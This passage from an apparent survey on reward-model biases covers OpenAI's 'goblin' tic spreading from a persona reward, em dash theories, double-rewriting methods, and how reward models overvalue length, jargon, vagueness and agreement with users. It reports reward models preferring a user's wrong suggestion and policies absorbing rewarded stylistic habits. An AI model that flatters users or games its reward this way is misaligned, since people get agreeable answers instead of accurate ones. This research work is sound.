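OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also increased without the prompt. The company tracked both conditions during training and found nearly the same relative increase in each. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins quadrupled from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might also have quadrupled without the prompt, from 0.013% to 0.052%.

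OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. That is plausible, but the two rates would also rise together if another reward favoured mentions of goblins throughout training. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI does not report one.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when such a habit spreads. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When they trained Qwen3-4B with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, much like Nerdy, the habit stayed mostly under that prompt, with a gap of 62 percentage points between it and the others.

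Zhao and colleagues found that habits spread more when the training prompt puts the model in an internal state close to its default one. Earlier training also matters, since the average gap for goblins across three prompts was about 64 points but fell to 5 when the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt. Their models learned from examples that all contained the word, which is much cruder than a reward. Still, the results suggest that a habit learned under a playful prompt doesn't automatically spread, and that ChatGPT's earlier training may have made spreading easier.

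Overused words can also spread through training data, because companies often train new models on answers written by earlier ones. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward for playfulness makes a model mention goblins more often, some of the resulting answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model starts out mentioning goblins more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

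Such a loop can mislead anyone who looks for the cause in the newest model. If GPT-5.5 learned the word "goblin" from its examples, the word would already be common before reinforcement learning began, even if none of the model's current rewards favoured it. An investigator could then wrongly conclude that rewards had nothing to do with the habit. The same problem affects the finding that "not X, but Y" becomes more common during supervised fine-tuning. If the examples came from an earlier model trained on preferences, the raters' taste could have entered through them.

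OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the loop contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before the company found the cause, so its own training may still have included the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. It also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The exception is needed because counting words doesn't distinguish a tic from ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the situation requires.

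### What the goblins say about raters

OpenAI never says that human raters produced the Nerdy reward. The reward could have come from people's comparisons, from a language model that judged how well each answer fitted the personality, or from both. The investigation is good evidence that a reward can spread a word, but it isn't evidence that people preferred answers with goblins. OpenAI mentions only that some people find the habit delightful and others find it annoying.

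The account also comes from OpenAI itself, and nobody outside the company can check it because OpenAI published neither the outputs nor the rewards. OpenAI also gave no effect sizes and didn't report how often goblins appeared in absolute terms. By contrast, the published rates from Meta's test of heart reactions let readers estimate how little the word "bye" contributed to the rise in hearts.

### The em dash

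The em dash, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing, has not been similarly traced to a reward signal. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) attributes models' use of it partly to training data full of Markdown, in which dashes and similar marks separate units of text. According to this theory, a model told to write plain prose drops its headings and bullet points but keeps the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation.

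Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for six of the models.

| Model | Ordinary request | Told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

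Em dash rates in eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 behave as the theory predicts, but Claude and Gemini used almost no em dashes once they stopped using Markdown. Freeburg attributes such differences to what each company did after the initial training.

The only before-and-after comparison uses Llama 3.1 8B. The base version wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and after further training the Instruct version wrote none in 9,241. Freeburg takes the four as a sign of a tendency that later training can strengthen or suppress. But that is only 0.49 per 1,000 words, far below the human average, so it is poor evidence that Markdown makes models overuse em dashes.

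Freeburg proposes that RLHF raised the rate of em dashes in other models because raters, many of them technical workers, think prose with em dashes sounds precise and articulate. The paper contains no ratings, so this is a hypothesis. Other explanations include the many em dashes in digitised nineteenth-century books and the mark's association with educated writing. Freeburg considers both compatible with the Markdown theory, and acknowledges that the theory is difficult to test. It fits any result, since later training can be said to have amplified the tendency in a model that uses many em dashes or suppressed it in one that uses none. Scoring answers to the same prompt with and without em dashes, as OpenAI did for goblins, would at least show whether a reward favours them.

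## Rewritten answers: testing whether style alone moves the score

The most direct way to test whether a style raises an answer's score is to rewrite the answer in that style, keep its content the same, and score both versions. If the two versions differ only in a bulleted list, the list must have caused any difference in score. Correlations between style markers and scores are a substitute for this experiment, which used to require people to write each rewrite by hand. Language models can now produce thousands of rewrites cheaply, but they tend to change more than they are instructed to.

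### Why researchers rewrite twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to show that a rewrite meant to change one feature can change others. They tested whether a reward model's score depends on whether a review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference. To create a misleading correlation, they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every review to start with the other kind of letter and told it to change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos.

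Rewriting also removes typos, so comparing each original with its rewrite would mix the effects of the first letter and the typos. Reber and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite each rewrite to restore the original kind of opening, then compared the two rewritten versions. Neither has typos, so typos can't explain a difference between them.

Let *w* be 1 if an answer has the feature under study and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be a rewrite of answer *y* that gives the feature the value *w*. The estimated effect of the feature on the reward *R* is an average over all *n* answers:

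$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big(R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0))\Big) + \sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big(R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0))\Big)\right]$$

Both sums subtract the score of a version without the feature from the score of a version with it. Neither uses the scores of the original answers.

Two of the reviews show how much this matters.

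| | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Started with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the originals directly gives a vowel effect of −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, close to the expected zero. Across the whole sample, the double-rewriting estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates became more negative.

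Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The unintended changes must follow the same pattern in both directions, so GPT-4o must correct typos equally often whether it is adding a vowel or removing one. They must also affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present, which would not be true if a reward model penalised typos more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones.

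### How much of the length effect survives

Reber and colleagues tested public reward models and found that plain comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, but smaller effects for positive sentiment. They suggest that the models' supposed length bias may be mostly an artefact of plain comparisons.

Their printed examples, which include eight randomly chosen forum answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter, show how this can happen. The longer version scores an average of 0.019 higher than the shorter one when one of the two is the original, but only 0.002 higher when both are rewrites. Some of the originals were short and untidy, with missing capitals and run-together lists, and GPT-4o tidied them as it lengthened them. Eight examples are too few to measure the effect of length, but they suggest that tidiness accounts for much of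 what looked like a reward for length.

Singhal and colleagues tested different reward models, so this result doesn't overturn their earlier finding that reward models had magnified a slight preference for length in their training data. The two methods also measure different things. Double rewriting mainly estimates how extra wording affects the score, because an instruction to lengthen an answer and change nothing else should add few new points. A plain correlation also includes the benefit of a fuller explanation.

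Double rewriting can also change how well an attempt to remove bias appears to have worked. One of the reward models was a version of another that its developers had retrained to remove several biases, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, the retraining reduced length bias less than a plain comparison suggested, and it may have introduced a penalty for complex answers.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

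*RATE* measures only what reward models prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used the same double rewriting to build pairs that people could judge too. The pairs varied in length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. In the jargon example, a sentence about keeping a healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

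The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. With roughly 90 usable pairs for each feature, gaps of 26 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The models also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. For that comparison, the human raters were three of the researchers, because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

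For lists, reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Reward models and people each chose the more agreeable version in roughly half of the pairs, whereas LLM judges chose it in about 75% to 85%.

Similar overall rates can hide disagreement about individual answers. On sycophancy, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the reward models were poor at predicting when people would prefer an agreeable answer. Disagreement on structure was lower (12.6%), but partly because both usually chose the structured version. Two judges who each picked that version at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

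Some of the disagreement comes from the human raters. The study scores agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two-thirds for a two-to-one vote, so the average can't fall below 67%. It was 71.9% for length, which implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs. Three different raters would have produced a different majority on many of the other pairs, and no reward model could have matched both groups.

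The training data help explain the reward models' preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. Answers with jargon may often have been better informed, and a reward model can't easily be trained to separate the two qualities from votes alone. When rewriting separated jargon from expertise, people mostly rejected the answers with jargon, but the reward models still scored them higher almost half the time.

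### Do reward models rely on style more than raters do?

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined this question on a much larger scale. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, they treated the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one.

To measure reliance on style, they used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

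$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

One variable is 1 if the first answer in a pair is longer, and the other is 1 if the reward model picks the first answer. Each *n* counts the pairs with that combination of values, and a dot in place of a value means the count includes both values of that variable. A second phi coefficient uses the voters' choice instead of the reward model's.

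For example, suppose voters preferred the longer answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the longer answer came first in half of the pairs. The counts *n*₁₁ and *n*₀₀ are then 300 each, *n*₁₀ and *n*₀₁ are 200 each, and phi is (300 × 300 − 200 × 200) / (500 × 500) = 0.2.

Wang and colleagues found that the reward models' choices correlated more strongly with length and with the amount of Markdown than the voters' choices did. Early in training, the models picked the voters' favourite 82% of the time when it was the longer answer, but 57% when it was the shorter one. In the example above, a reward model with these accuracies would pick the longer answer about 664 times in 1,000, which gives a phi of 0.33.

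However, a higher phi doesn't prove that a reward model overvalues length. As with the correlations on WebGPT, a model that has learned little besides length will consistently score the longer answer higher, even if the gap implies only a slightly better chance that people prefer it. To show that a model does overvalue length, researchers would also need to compare the size of its score gaps with how often people prefer the longer answer.

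The models' choices tended to correlate less with style as the models grew and were trained on more data. Accuracy kept improving on pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, without falling on the other pairs. This suggests that the models gradually learned to use better evidence than length. When Wang and colleagues used the models to pick the best of 256 answers, the chosen answers also became shorter with more training, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one.

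These improvements didn't make the models better at predicting votes on Chatbot Arena. The researchers think this is partly because Arena's voters reward style, while the larger models rely on it less. Adding length and formatting to the prediction, much as Arena's style control does, made a substantial difference for Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, but little for HelpSteer2, a dataset whose trained annotators followed detailed guidelines. A reward model can therefore score worse on a test of human preference because it relies less on style.

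### A hundred pairs can create a bias

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with bold text showed that a few hundred training pairs can bias a reward model. They repeated the experiment with lists. After they removed every example with a list from the training data, the reward model showed almost no preference between otherwise identical answers, scoring the one with a list higher 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won.

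| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Answer with a list scored higher | Answer with bold text scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The base dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs. Adding that many created most of the preference for lists, while the preference for bold text took about 500. The two answers in each added pair differed only in format, so the reward model could reduce its error only by learning the format. In ordinary data, answers differ in many ways, so the same number of pairs would probably have less effect.

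Removing lists from the data did not stop the trained chat model from using them. Zhang and colleagues used the reward model trained on list-free data to rank a chat model's answers, then trained the chat model on the rankings with DPO. The chat model used even more lists than before, although the reward model had been almost neutral about lists when tested on answers that were otherwise identical. The reward model may have preferred fuller or clearer answers that happened to contain lists. A rewriting test would miss this because it changes only the list.

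Policies that generated new answers during training, and had the reward model score them, came to use the formats more than policies that learned from a fixed set of answers. The first kind used the formats about as much after 20,000 prompts as the second kind did after 60,000.

### From the reward model to the policy's style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the test that pairs correct and wrong answers in three styles, gives a small example of the problem. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence stating that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

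The most accurate overall of nearly 40 reward models was right 89.0% of the time when the correct answer had the more elaborate style. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the model was right only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

To see whether this affects policies, Liu and colleagues took four policies trained with PPO, each using a reward model fitted to a different preference dataset of 60,000 examples. They scored each policy on an automatic chat benchmark with and without style control. Policies lost less of their score under style control when their reward models were better at recognising plainly written correct answers in the chat part of *RM-Bench*.

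This is consistent with policies inheriting their reward models' preferences, but four cases are weak evidence. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24. The datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, which could have affected the policies' style in other ways. Across mathematics, programming and safety tasks, the correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the policies' performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07).

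A reward model can be accurate on these hard pairs and still be influenced by style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct was right on 69.4% of them, but on only 57.5% of the pairs in which the correct answer was the more elaborate one. It seems to score plain answers higher, so a policy trained on it might become terse.

### Newer reward models can dislike long answers

*One Bias After Another* found the usual preference for length reversed in several newer reward models. On school mathematics questions, an older model was better at picking the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models did worse when it was wordy, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and the correction appears to have gone too far.

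The method the researchers used for hedges also reduced length bias in both directions. They then had the reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias evidently caused few of these models' wrong choices on this task.

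### Three biases with different remedies

A preference for lists or long answers can come from the raters, the reward model or the way the policy learns, and correcting the wrong source can do harm.

If raters prefer the restyled version even though the content is the same, the preference comes from them and not from the reward model. It may need no correction if the style helps readers. If it arises because raters don't check the facts, developers should change how the raters work. Retraining the reward model to ignore their votes would leave the facts unchecked and discard preferences that serve readers well.

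If the reward model favours the restyled version much more often than people do, it needs correcting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* corrected reward models by rewriting rejected answers to add the unwanted feature, then training the models to prefer the original chosen answer. The share of pairs in which they preferred the answer with more jargon fell by about 26 points, to near the human rate, and their disagreement with people fell by 17 points. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

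The same treatment did not help with lists. Disagreement between people and reward models rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though this increase could also be chance. There was little reason to train against lists, because people and reward models already mostly agreed on them.

Zhang and colleagues tried a different correction that gives the reward model two outputs. They trained one to track the amount of formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it, so that developers can use the second as the reward. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to about 55%, with almost no loss of accuracy on a general test. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists also reduced the bias, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

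A habit can also appear in the policy when neither people nor the reward model favour it in isolation. Lists, for example, spread under a reward model that was neutral towards them. Correcting the reward model's response to lists would do little here. Developers would have to examine the policy's answers during training, find what the high-scoring ones with lists have in common, and check whether the supervised fine-tuning examples already contained the habit. *One Bias After Another* didn't train any policies, so its results can't show which reward-model biases a policy would pick up.

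### When style and content can't be separated

Rewriting works best for features such as bold text, which a program can remove without changing any words. Tone is much harder to change on its own. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make answers more cautious, but these also changed the content of the answers, and rewriting an existing answer can do the same.

In one example in *RATE*, an answer lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to provide. GPT-4o was told to make the sentiment negative and changed "able" to "unable". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the answer positive again. The score may have fallen because the negative version was false, rather than because of its sentiment. Rewriting twice can't remove this error, because only the negative version contains the false claim.

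Some answers have no natural version in the other style. When GPT-4o had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it rewrote the question as whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to find such cases and avoided datasets where they were common. They acknowledge that the quality of a rewrite is a matter of judgment.

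A rewrite meant to change one stylistic feature can also change another. In the example of vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one uses headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". The reward models strongly favoured structure, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may have been a preference for headings. If GPT-4o adds headings mainly when it makes an answer vaguer, the error depends on the direction of the rewrite and doesn't cancel out.

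The rewriter's own style is another confounder. *One Bias After Another* estimated how typical an answer is of one language model by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under nine others. Rewards correlated with this measure for every reward model tested. The average strength was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A comparison between a person's answer and a model's rewrite may therefore partly measure a preference for that model's prose. Double rewriting largely avoids this by putting both versions in the rewriter's style, but it then measures a feature's effect on the score in GPT-4o's prose, which could differ from its effect in a person's writing.

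To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, researchers can keep the answers the same and change the user's message. *One Bias After Another* took questions that a reward model had scored correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions, depending on the model. Since the answers had not changed, the suggestion must have caused the shift.
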